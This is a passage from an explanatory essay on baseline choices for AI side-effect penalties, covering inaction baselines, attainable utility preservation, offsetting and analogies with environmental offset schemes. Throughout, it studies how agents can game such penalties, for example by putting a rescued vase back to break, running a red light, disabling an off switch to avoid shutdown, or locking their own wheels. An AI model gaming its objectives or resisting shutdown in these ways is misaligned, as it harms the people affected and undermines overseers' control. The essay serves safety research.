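The researchers prevent this by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing for as many steps as the real agent has been acting. Both agents then attempt the future task, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. In a world without chance, this equals the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Once the human has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, a task that needs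 the sushi is worth 0 there, so the smaller value is 0 and the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. As Krakovna and colleagues put it, the agent becomes "indifferent to future tasks that are not achievable" by default.

The link with relative reachability takes one line of algebra:

γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ)

The right-hand side is the truncated difference. The real agent can't change γⁿ′, so rewarding it for the smaller value gives it the same incentives as penalizing the truncated difference.

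Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, rewrite the bonus as a product, γⁿ′ × γ^max(n − n′, 0). The first factor depends only on the baseline and weights everything the agent does to that state. This weight shrinks as the state gets harder to reach in the baseline, and is 0 if the state is out of reach. With γ = 0.99, a state 300 steps away in the baseline has a weight of about 0.05, so the agent can destroy access to it with almost no penalty.

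The 2020 paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has one if some other policy would earn it more than doing nothing once its task reward is removed. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filter removes this incentive in any deterministic environment, because the bonus for a task can never exceed γⁿ′, which is exactly what doing nothing earns.

They tested the filter in a new version of the sushi world, in which the route through the sushi is longer. The agent interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. In four other gridworlds, with boxes or vases in the way, the estimated version caused the same number of side effects with the filter as without it. This doesn't show that the filter has no downside, because nothing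 in those four worlds breaks or disappears unless the agent does something, so the filter had nothing to remove.

### Leaving alone and destroying

Suppose an item would be lost under the inaction baseline, and the agent can rescue it, leave it or destroy it. Once the item would have been lost anyway, leaving it and destroying it lead to the same state. A penalty that compares only states must therefore be the same for both, and to prevent interference it can't be higher than the penalty for a rescue. Under the truncated difference, all three penalties are 0. This gives the agent no reason to snatch the sandwich, but it also lets the agent destroy a doomed crate without penalty.

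Switching to the absolute difference doesn't help. As in the store example, destroying a doomed item still adds 0 to the penalty, and only rescuing one increases it.

A designer can prevent interference without leaving harm unpenalised, but only by using something other than a comparison of outcomes. A robot with a rule against touching anything off its route neither rescues things nor destroys them. However, someone has to write that rule for each new place, and impact measures were meant to avoid that work.

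A fuller description of the state also helps in some cases. In the baseline, someone eats the sandwich. If the agent throws it away, that person stays hungry, and the penalty includes this if the state records hunger. This protects things that people are about to use up better than things about to go to waste, because when a flood takes a crate, for example, nobody gains anything that could show up in the comparison.

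Chance makes it harder to prevent interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room in which a person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose we simulate the reference agent's world separately from the real one. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it guards the vase in the real world, that probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has a reason to interfere. The researchers would prefer both worlds to share the same random events, so that the probability would be 0.9 either way and guarding would gain the agent nothing. They don't see how to do this outside a simulation, because nobody can replay random events in the real world.

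With shared luck, an agent that can't foresee the accident would also be properly deterred from breaking the vase, since it would face nine tenths of the full penalty on average. Rounding the odds, as the flood forecast did, would remove that deterrent whenever the accident was more likely than not.

### What happens by default

Krakovna and colleagues answer at least part of this by saying that the baseline represents what happens by default, and need not be safe or good. Doing nothing can end badly, but the agent doesn't cause that outcome, so they don't count it as a side effect.

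Krakovna defended the same view in the comments on a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A reader asked whether an impact measure should also judge how good the baseline is. Krakovna replied that the baseline is not meant to show what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Krakovna added that if an agent is never deployed and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

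This is convincing for an agent that stands by, but it doesn't cover one that does the damage itself. That agent caused the loss, even though something else would otherwise have caused it. The comparison gives the same result for both agents because it doesn't record who did what.

Krakovna and colleagues concede a version of the problem in their 2018 paper. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it faces no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Their example concerns a baseline that restarts at every action, but the initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a moving car from a human, a case that Lindner and colleagues raise. In that baseline, the car crashes soon after the handover, and everything the crash destroys stays destroyed for the rest of the journey.

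Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, perhaps one designed by experts. If the car in the baseline stays on the road, spilling the coffee counts as harm again. But this baseline is no longer a neutral default. If the safe policy would have prevented some accident, the agent is penalised for letting that accident happen, so it has a reason to interfere. Lindner and colleagues describe designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

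### Later tests

These gridworld experiments are old by 2026, and the methods scale badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the work of naively estimating reachability between every pair of states grows with the square of the number of states. Ten crates, each either intact or crushed, give 1,024 states and about a million pairs. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins.

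*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger environment, a game of growing and dying cells, as a benchmark for side effects, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility to it. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna called SafeLife the most complex environment in which anyone had tested impact measures, and she still considered the choice of baseline an open question.

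The zero penalty follows from the formula, so a bigger world or a better learner won't remove it. It is much less clear how often it would affect a real agent, and most work on language-model agents doesn't address this. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by these agents in evaluation rather than in training. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses an old gridworld in which pushing a box into a corner raises the agent's score from 43 to 45 but lowers its hidden safety score from 43 to 35. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel language-model agents will use to avoid killing animals.

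*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests an explicit penalty. Its agents could do each other favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. The penalty cut the share of traps that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). The experiment shows that a penalty can reduce harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show what happens when the outsiders' work was going to be lost anyway.

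No one seems to have tested the zero penalty directly, though the test would be easy to build. A vase would sit on a conveyor belt in the agent's shortest path, and a few steps later it would fall off the belt and break. A second run would use the same layout with the belt switched off. An agent with an initial inaction baseline should go around the vase when the belt is off. When the belt is on, it should go straight through the vase if the detour would lose it more points than those few steps of penalty.

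## Does comparing with inaction at every step solve the problem?

The greenhouse robot could trample its plants without penalty because its baseline was a world where it had done nothing since its first day, and the plants there were long dead. An obvious remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts the comparison before every action. Each action is compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The plants are alive today and would survive one idle step, so trampling them counts as harm again.

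### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline together with a new deviation measure, attainable utility preservation or AUP. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing,

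penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then receives

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could otherwise have achieved. If the only auxiliary goal is to stack crates, worth 8 points after an idle step and 6 after the robot crushes a few, the share is 2/8 and the robot loses 0.25λ. Relative reachability is a close relative in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state.

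Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, using thirty by default, and found that as few as five were enough. They attribute this to correlation between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, so protecting a few random ones tends to protect the one the designer forgot.

AUP was tested in five gridworlds, each of which allowed a different mistake: shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. AUP avoided all five. With a starting-state baseline instead, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled the switch. With an initial inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt to break, which is a case of offsetting. With a truncated difference, it disabled the switch.

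These results explain most of the baseline's appeal. Like the initial inaction baseline, it gives the agent no reason to interfere. It also doesn't reward offsetting, because it penalizes the agent for each effect once, when the agent causes it. It never penalizes doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also wanted to account for people's responses to the agent's actions, and a baseline that restarts at every step includes the responses so far.

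The stepwise baseline is also convenient because it can be computed from the previous state alone, a feature called the Markov property, whereas the initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed. In their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that none of the penalties they tried led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline. In July 2020 Krakovna, posting as Vika, described this baseline as "currently considered the best choice".

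Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons and penalizes only negative effects. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP penalty in a design for agents that accept shutdown, to discourage irreversible actions.

### Harm that arrives late

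Restarting the baseline at every step can miss delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the fall takes three steps, and the vase scores 1 while whole and 0 once broken. One step after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline the agent still holds it. The vase is whole in both cases, so the measured harm is 1 − 1 = 0.

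At the next step, the baseline restarts with the vase already falling. At the third step, the vase hits the pavement, but it would have done so even if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so the calculated harm is 0 − 0 = 0. The broken vase is now part of the baseline, and the agent is never penalized for it.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. When the agent lets go of the vase, the designer runs two rollouts. One starts with the vase in the air and ends with it in pieces. The other starts with the vase in the agent's hand, where it stays whole. The difference is 1, and the agent is penalized for it as soon as it lets go.

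AUP needs rollouts for another reason. Turner and colleagues describe an agent whose only auxiliary goal earns one point for every step it stays on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty should be the whole value of staying on, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points with the γ of 0.996 from their experiments. Without rollouts, the penalty is only 1 point because the action is compared with Qᵢ(s, ∅). That is the value of waiting one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal optimally, which here means disabling the switch at the second step.

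In the experiments, the version of AUP without rollouts left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those weights, the agent also never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent lost all its auxiliary goals at once.

Rollouts have a drawback of their own, though, because they bring back the forecast of what will be lost anyway. Take a vase on a conveyor belt, three steps from falling off. Without rollouts, an agent that smashes it pays in full, since the vase would have survived one idle step. Krakovna and colleagues' version of the rollout adds up all future steps, and gives each one less weight than the one before. An item that would have stayed safe forever counts as 1. An item that would have been past saving after k idle steps counts as

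1 − γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, the vase on the belt counts as 0.03, so smashing it incurs 3% of the full penalty. If each step is a day, plants that would die after thirty days without water count as 0.26.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts only at their end, which in their experiments was at most nine steps away. The vase on the belt is broken in both by then, so smashing it adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this version also misses any harm that occurs after the end point. A designer who shortens the rollout to protect the vase on the belt may therefore miss the vase falling from the tower.

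### Running a red light

Even a perfect rollout misses harm that the agent has set in motion and could still prevent. Vika's post gives the example of an agent that has to drive along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps rolling if the agent does nothing. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing.

Suppose the pedestrian's death counts as 10 and λ is 1. Arriving adds 30 points, each step subtracts one point, and the trip takes five steps, or seven if the agent stops at the light. We count the death once and ignore discounting and differences such as the car's position.

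| | Stepwise with rollouts, truncated difference | Stepwise with rollouts, absolute difference | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for accelerating | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty for running the light | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty for stopping | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Final score if it runs the light | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Final score if it stops | 13 | 3 | 23 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 when it accelerates, because the car will hit the pedestrian if it keeps rolling but not if it stays parked. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later stops. When it reaches the light, the baseline restarts with the car already moving, so the pedestrian's death is now the default outcome. Running the light adds no penalty, while stopping loses two steps. Under the absolute difference, stopping also adds another penalty of 10, because the pedestrian's survival departs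 from the baseline.

The initial inaction baseline compares every outcome with a world in which the car never left. The pedestrian is alive in that world, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 for running the light and none for stopping.

Changing λ doesn't fix the stepwise baseline. With a truncated difference, a larger λ raises the penalty for the trip whichever way the agent drives, so the agent runs the light at any λ below 2.5 and stays at home above that. Under the initial inaction baseline, any λ above 0.2 makes it stop.

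The same thing happens in an example from Krakovna and colleagues. An agent opens the front door to go shopping and then has no reason to close it, because the baseline now includes the wind blowing in and breaking a vase.

Because of this problem, they recommended the initial inaction baseline in 2020, even though it permits offsetting. Krakovna had earlier thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but by the 2021 AXRP interview she considered it the wrong choice.

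Krakovna suggests two ways to give the initial inaction baseline the Markov property too. One is to pick one random state from the inaction rollout as the baseline, which only requires a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The other is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a simulation of the agent's whole plan with one of inaction, which requires a model of everything the agent might do.

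In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the red-light example shows the need for an impact measure that accounts for what events mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make that distinction, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo a delayed effect of either kind. The table supports Krakovna, because the agent still runs the light even though the death already has a weight of 10.

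Another commenter suggested comparing each outcome with the current state, in which the pedestrian is still alive. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is on now and could stay on would count letting someone switch it off as a huge change.

Lindner and colleagues blame the rollouts, in which the simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that jumps therefore can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next. In the red-light example with a truncated difference, an agent that intends to stop would then get no penalty for accelerating, and would score 23 instead of 13.

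This only works if the agent sticks to its plan. When it reaches the light, it has lost no points so far, and the death is still the default outcome. If it can choose again at that point, it will run the light and score 25. If the simulation includes this change of plan, the agent loses the 10 points when it accelerates, as before.

A recent insurance scheme for AI agents has a similar structure. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets a price for each action before the agent takes it:

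toll = max(0, risk if the agent takes the action − risk if it takes a safe default)

The default is the least committing action that serves the same purpose, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract specifies the default in advance so that an operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll smallest. It also specifies what the agent is assumed to do afterwards, which doesn't have to be nothing.

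But the max means that an agent earns nothing by reducing a risk. Suppose it schedules a thousand mistaken emails for noon, and the toll is calculated as if it won't cancel them. It pays when it schedules them and gets nothing back if it cancels them at 11:59. The scheme does close another loophole that step-by-step charges might open, because an agent can't lower its total toll within one insured area by cutting a large action into small ones. The proof assumes that the running total of the agent's exposure captures everything relevant about its earlier actions there.

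### When doing nothing is a disaster

The initial inaction baseline gives the right answer at the red light only because the car starts at rest. If the agent took over a car already rolling towards the crossing, that baseline would not penalize running the light either.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent in effect takes over a moving car at every step, so spilling coffee on a winding road draws little or no penalty. Suppose the car would leave the road three steps after the agent let go of the wheel. The baseline then compares a rollout in which the agent spills the coffee and the car crashes with one in which the car crashes with the coffee still in its cup. If we compare only the states after the crash, there is no penalty for the spill. If we sum over all the steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the coffee's value.

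The same discount applies to everything else the crash would destroy, including the passengers. It also lasts for the whole drive, because the imagined crash is always three steps away, even after the driver has kept the car on the road for an hour. People outside the car keep their full protection unless the crash would have hit them.

A cleaning robot can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but inaction is not safe in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. Lindner and colleagues consider this especially serious for the stepwise baseline, because it compares the agent's action with stopping in the middle of the task. They suggest using safe policies as the reference instead. Another possible reference, which Marklund and colleagues credit to Kosoy, is the performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human.

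Inaction can be a poor comparison even when it is safe. Lindner and colleagues describe environments so sensitive that any action, even an ordinary movement, eventually leads to a very different world. The penalty for any action is then large, so the designer has to lower λ to get the agent to do any work. The lower λ may also make the penalty for serious damage too small to deter it. Better forecasting makes this worse, because an agent that can trace the distant effects of each movement is penalized for more of them.

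### Paying to restrict oneself

Armstrong raised another objection to the stepwise baseline in a post now titled *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He argued that impact penalties can make an agent give up reward now to restrict the choices it will have later, which means its preferences are inconsistent over time.

In the post, a robot's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button. Suppose pressing it is worth one point, so that from n steps away the goal is worth γⁿ. The robot starts seven steps from the button. The route to its real destination takes it to three steps from the button, then back to seven steps away. Under the stepwise baseline with an absolute difference, the penalty is γ³ − γ⁷ on the way in and the same on the way out, for a total of 0.50 when γ = 0.9.

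Now suppose the button is to the south, and the robot can permanently lock its wheels so that it can never go south. Locking them puts the button out of reach, which incurs a single penalty of γ⁷, or 0.48. The rest of the walk adds no penalty, so the robot is better off locking its wheels. Armstrong points out that this is odd, since the robot never meant to go south. It locks its wheels only because the penalty depends on what it could have done.

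Locking the wheels also removes the penalty for further damage. Three steps from the button, a robot with working wheels would incur a penalty of 0.73 for crushing the button by tipping a shelf onto it. A robot with locked wheels would incur no penalty for this, because it couldn't have pressed the button anyway. It has already incurred a penalty of 0.48 for what amounts to a lost label.

One reply to Armstrong's argument is that the effect depends on the numbers. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.08 for the walk and 0.93 for the lock, so the robot doesn't lock its wheels. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996, which makes the lock even less attractive in this layout.

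The flaw may come from measuring impact by the agent's own abilities, which the agent can change, rather than from the stepwise baseline. As the post's title suggests, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same flaw. Under either of them, the robot is penalized whenever it is fewer than seven steps from the button, and it could avoid the penalty by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than seven turns. A penalty that counted broken buttons would be the same with or without the lock.

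Whether the robot is "inconsistent" depends on how we describe it. If we treat the lock as part of the state of the world, the robot consistently pursues an ordinary reward that depends on the last two states, but it locks its wheels under either description.

### What each baseline leaves free

Each baseline leaves a different kind of harm free or nearly free.

| Baseline | Harm it leaves free or nearly free | Example |
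|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Harm to things that arrived after the agent started | Crushing a crate that someone delivered this morning |
| Initial inaction | Harm to things that would be gone by now had the agent never acted | Trampling plants that the agent has kept alive |
| Stepwise inaction without rollouts | Harm that arrives more than one step after the action | Dropping a vase from a tower |
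| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Harm that the agent has already set in motion, and harm to things that would soon be lost if it did nothing from now on | Running the red light, spilling coffee on a winding road |

Which of the two inaction baselines is better therefore depends on the job. The initial inaction baseline protects both the pedestrian and the coffee when a parked car is about to set off, but it protects none of the plants when a robot has looked after a greenhouse for a year. The stepwise baseline protects those plants at least partly.

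## Why would an agent undo the good it has done?

An agent with an initial inaction baseline brakes at the red light because braking brings the world closer to the one in which the car never left. The same incentive can make an agent destroy what its designer wanted it to save. Both are cases of offsetting, in which an agent reverses effects of its earlier actions to return to the baseline.

### A rescued vase goes back on the belt

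Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor-belt gridworld to test for this. A vase travels along the belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. An episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. The agent should take the vase off the belt and then leave it alone.

With no impact penalty, the agent did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means a broken vase. With a penalty that used an initial inaction baseline and the discounted version of relative reachability, it scored 0. It took the vase off the belt and collected its 50 points, but the penalty, which was meant to prevent damage, led it to put the vase back, and the vase broke.

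Suppose, as a simplified penalty, that the agent loses λ points at every step where the vase's condition differs from the baseline. In the baseline, the vase breaks at step 4. The agent rescues it at step 2. If it then leaves the vase alone, the two worlds differ from step 4 to step 20, and the agent ends with 50 − 17λ. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, they differ only at steps 4 and 5, and the agent ends with 50 − 2λ. The agent therefore puts the vase back if λ is between 0 and 25 and never touches it if λ is above 25, so no positive λ makes it rescue the vase for good. In the experiment, too, the best score among the eight weights was 0.

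This is the strongest form of the lost-label problem. Under a truncated difference, the agent received no penalty for crushing a labelled crate, but here it scores better by destroying the vase. The forecast is correct, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. But, as with the hiker on the ledge, the baseline leaves out the agent's own rescue.

### Why some measures escaped

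The researchers combined the three baselines with several deviation measures. One of these, unreachability, counts only how hard it is to reach the baseline state from the actual state. The table shows what happened to the vase.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Safe | Broken | Safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Safe | Safe | Safe |
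| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Safe | Broken | Safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Safe | Broken | Safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Safe | Broken | Safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Safe | Sometimes broken | Safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Safe | Broken | Safe |

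The starting-state baseline does well because the vase was whole at the start. The stepwise baseline removes all offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the one mixed result occurred because learning hadn't converged.

Truncation ignores gains such as a saved vase, but it didn't always help because saving the vase also moves the agent further from states where the vase is broken. Suppose the agent would need six steps to put the vase back and let it break. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so those states are six steps closer. With γ = 0.99, their reachability for the agent that saved the vase is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, instead of 1. The discounted measure counts this as a small loss at every remaining step, and once the agent has its 50 points, it has no reason to accept even a small loss.

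Without discounting, the extra steps don't matter. The agent could still break the vase after rescuing it, so no states have become unreachable, and the truncated measure doesn't penalise the rescue. An absolute difference does penalise it, because the rescue makes states with an intact vase reachable when they otherwise wouldn't be.

In a world without chance, putting the vase back never adds an option, because the agent could already reach everything it can reach afterward. A measure that counts only lost options therefore never rewards putting it back. The agent still has a reason to close the front door on its way to the shop, because if it waits, the wind will break a vase that it can't mend. Krakovna and colleagues list undiscounted relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline among the combinations that did best across their gridworlds.

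The drawback is that the agent receives no penalty for damage it could repair in principle. A robot that takes a piano apart and leaves the pieces on the floor would receive no penalty if it could put them back together, even if it never will.

### A cured patient

Suppose an AI system is assigned to cure a woman of an infection that would kill her in June, and is rewarded when her tests come back clear. In the baseline she is dead from June onwards, so under an absolute difference every month she lives after that adds to the penalty. If she catches pneumonia in August, the system scores higher by letting her die than by treating her. Under a truncated difference, neither her death nor her survival adds to the penalty, so the system won't treat her if that takes any effort.

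A penalty based on statistics could put other people at risk as well. *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual number of deaths at its old level. The people who die may not be the ones it cured, because any death moves the total back toward the baseline.

The stepwise baseline would stop the system from undoing the cure later, but the system could build the reversal into the cure. Suppose it can choose between a lasting drug and one that makes the patient's tests come back clear now but stops working in June. If the penalty uses rollouts and an absolute difference, the temporary drug gets the lower penalty, because the patient then dies when she would have died anyway.

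### Undoing the means and undoing the result

In the 2020 post on baselines, Vika argues that whether offsetting is bad depends on whether the effect being offset is part of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it afterwards, since leaving it open could let strangers in and isn't part of the task. But putting the vase back on the belt would undo the task itself, which was to save the vase. Lindner and colleagues generalise this by proposing that an agent should reverse what it did on the way to completing the task, but not the consequences of completing it.

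A single job can have some effects that an agent should undo and others that it should leave in place. Suppose a robot plumber turns off the water to mend a leaking pipe. Afterwards it should turn the water back on and leave the pipe mended. But in the baseline the water is on and the pipe leaks, so the closed valve and the mended pipe both count as deviations. The robot can lower its penalty by opening the valve, and lower it further by breaking the pipe.

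The task reward could in theory stop an agent from undoing the good it has done, but designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. Lindner and colleagues note that the task's consequences, such as the vase staying whole, are often the reason for doing it. In all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, so most consequences earn the agent no reward and are subject only to the penalty.

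*Low impact* explains why exempting everything that follows from completing the task allows too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, people will notice the new colour, and that should be exempt. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, their spread would be exempt too, because it also follows from painting the cars. Telling acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires value judgements, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. The article considers exempting only typical consequences, since most ways of painting a car pink get noticed and few involve paint that spreads. This doesn't always work either, because an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity rather than aim for a typical amount.

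As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest limiting the comparison to a window of time, so that the agent has a reason to reverse its effects only within that window. They think some short-term offsetting is desirable, since a disruption meant to be temporary should be reversed, and that even undesirable offsetting may not be too bad if it is short-term. This seems reasonable for valves and doors, but a vase broken within the window stays broken. The length of the window also has little to do with whether an effect is a means or a result.

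### Two proposed repairs

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step where the task is still done, rather than once for taking the vase off the belt. If that reward is r per step and the penalty for the saved vase is λ, the agent gets r − λ for each step it leaves the vase safe and 0 for each step after the vase breaks, so it leaves the vase alone as long as r is larger than λ. They think it reasonable to expect a reward to describe what the agent should achieve.

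One of the three objections Lindner and colleagues raise is that a state in which the task is done can still contain harmful side effects. Suppose the plumber gets 10 points for every hour the pipe stays dry, and the easiest way to keep it dry is to cut off the whole street's water, which carries a penalty of 5 points an hour. A reward large enough to protect the pipe may also be large enough to make cutting off the water worthwhile.

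They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. A taxi, for example, earns something on every trip, and no state of the world shows that its work is done.

The last objection concerns shutdown. An agent that has already collected its whole reward loses nothing more from the task when it is switched off, while an agent that is rewarded over time loses the reward it has yet to receive. The reward could keep counting after shutdown, since the pipe can stay dry without the robot, but the robot would then have a reason to stay on and guard the pipe.

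The other repair, from Vika's post, changes the baseline instead of the reward. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the designer restarts the inaction baseline from the current state. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the new baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing and the vase stays safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as harm. Likewise, the cured patient is alive in her new baseline.

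Until the reward arrives, the comparison still goes back to the start, so a taxi that gets its reward at the end of the trip still has a reason to stop at the red light. Harm that is already on its way when the reward arrives is harder to handle. If the shopping agent collects its reward at the shop with the front door still open, the new baseline includes the wind and the broken vase. Vika proposes running inaction rollouts at each restart, so that the agent is penalized for the vase at that point. This gives it a reason to close the door before it gets to the shop, but no reason to go back if it forgot.

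The repair assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer gives none for partial progress. If a reward arrives at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and has the faults of the stepwise baseline. Tasks without a clear finish are therefore a problem for both repairs. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and needed a new kind of baseline.

### Credit for losses that would have happened

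In environmental policy, a developer who clears a forest has to offset the loss by securing an equal gain for nature somewhere else. The developer can plant new forest, but many schemes also give credit for an "averted loss", which means protecting existing forest that would otherwise have disappeared. That credit depends on a forecast of decline, just as the penalty for crushing a crate depended on a forecast of the flood.

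This kind of credit has been very common. *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons, 2017) reports that 82% of the state's offsets over ten years came from averted loss.

In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) examined the baselines behind credits for averted loss across Australia. Every jurisdiction allowed these credits, but few stated the rate of decline they assumed. Maron and colleagues inferred it from how each scheme calculated its credits. The assumed rates reached 4.2% a year and averaged more than five times the recent rate of woody vegetation loss.

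Suppose a developer wants to clear 136 hectares and offers to protect another 100. The scheme assumes that both sites would otherwise lose 4.2% a year, and that protection stops the loss completely. Under these assumptions, 58 of the 136 hectares and 42 of the 100 would be left after twenty years without the deal, or 100 in total. With the deal, the first site is gone and the second still has all its 100 hectares, so on paper there is no net loss. But if the true rate is a fifth of the assumed one, about 199 hectares would have survived without the deal, so the deal has halved what is left.

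Assuming too steep a decline helps the developer by making the cleared land look less valuable, as a lost label does, and by making protection of the other site look more valuable. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (2025) describes the first incentive and recommends capping the assumed rate, perhaps by measuring a similar uncleared site.

One possible defence of the steep baselines is that some of the schemes counted the condition of the vegetation as well as its area, and a forest can deteriorate without shrinking. Maron and colleagues found that condition would have to be falling fast to justify the baselines. In the schemes where they could separate condition from area, the assumptions about condition didn't support this defence.

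Even if the forecast is accurate and both sites would have lost 4.2% a year, the deal leaves only 100 hectares, the same area the decline would have left. Maron and colleagues call this "locking in" the decline. Before the deal, someone might still have found a way to slow the loss on the 136 hectares, but the clearing makes that impossible.

### Factories that made more waste

Credits for cutting greenhouse gases can have a worse effect, because a factory may be able to create the problem it is paid to solve. Under Joint Implementation, a trading scheme of the Kyoto Protocol, Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF₆. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10 a credit, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned more than €117,000, which was far more than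 it cost.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the three Russian projects began with safeguards against making extra waste for profit. In June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Waste gas rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels the plants had never reported. Most of the rise came from making more waste per tonne of product, rather than more product. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose well above historical levels.

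Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF₆ at one plant rose from 2% of useful SF₆ before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. The companies did not respond to requests for comment.

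The two older projects originally reported that their plants had already been destroying some of their HFC-23, which should have reduced the credits. In 2011 both projects declared this inaccurate and removed it from the calculation. A different auditing firm confirmed each version.

Some of the extra gas may never have been produced. The projects claimed to destroy between 93 and 199 tonnes of SF₆ a year, but Russia's national inventory had recorded emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before they began. Whether the gas was real matters less than one might expect, because the plants destroyed what they made. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the harm comes from the buyer of the credit, who emits an extra tonne believing that someone else has cut one.

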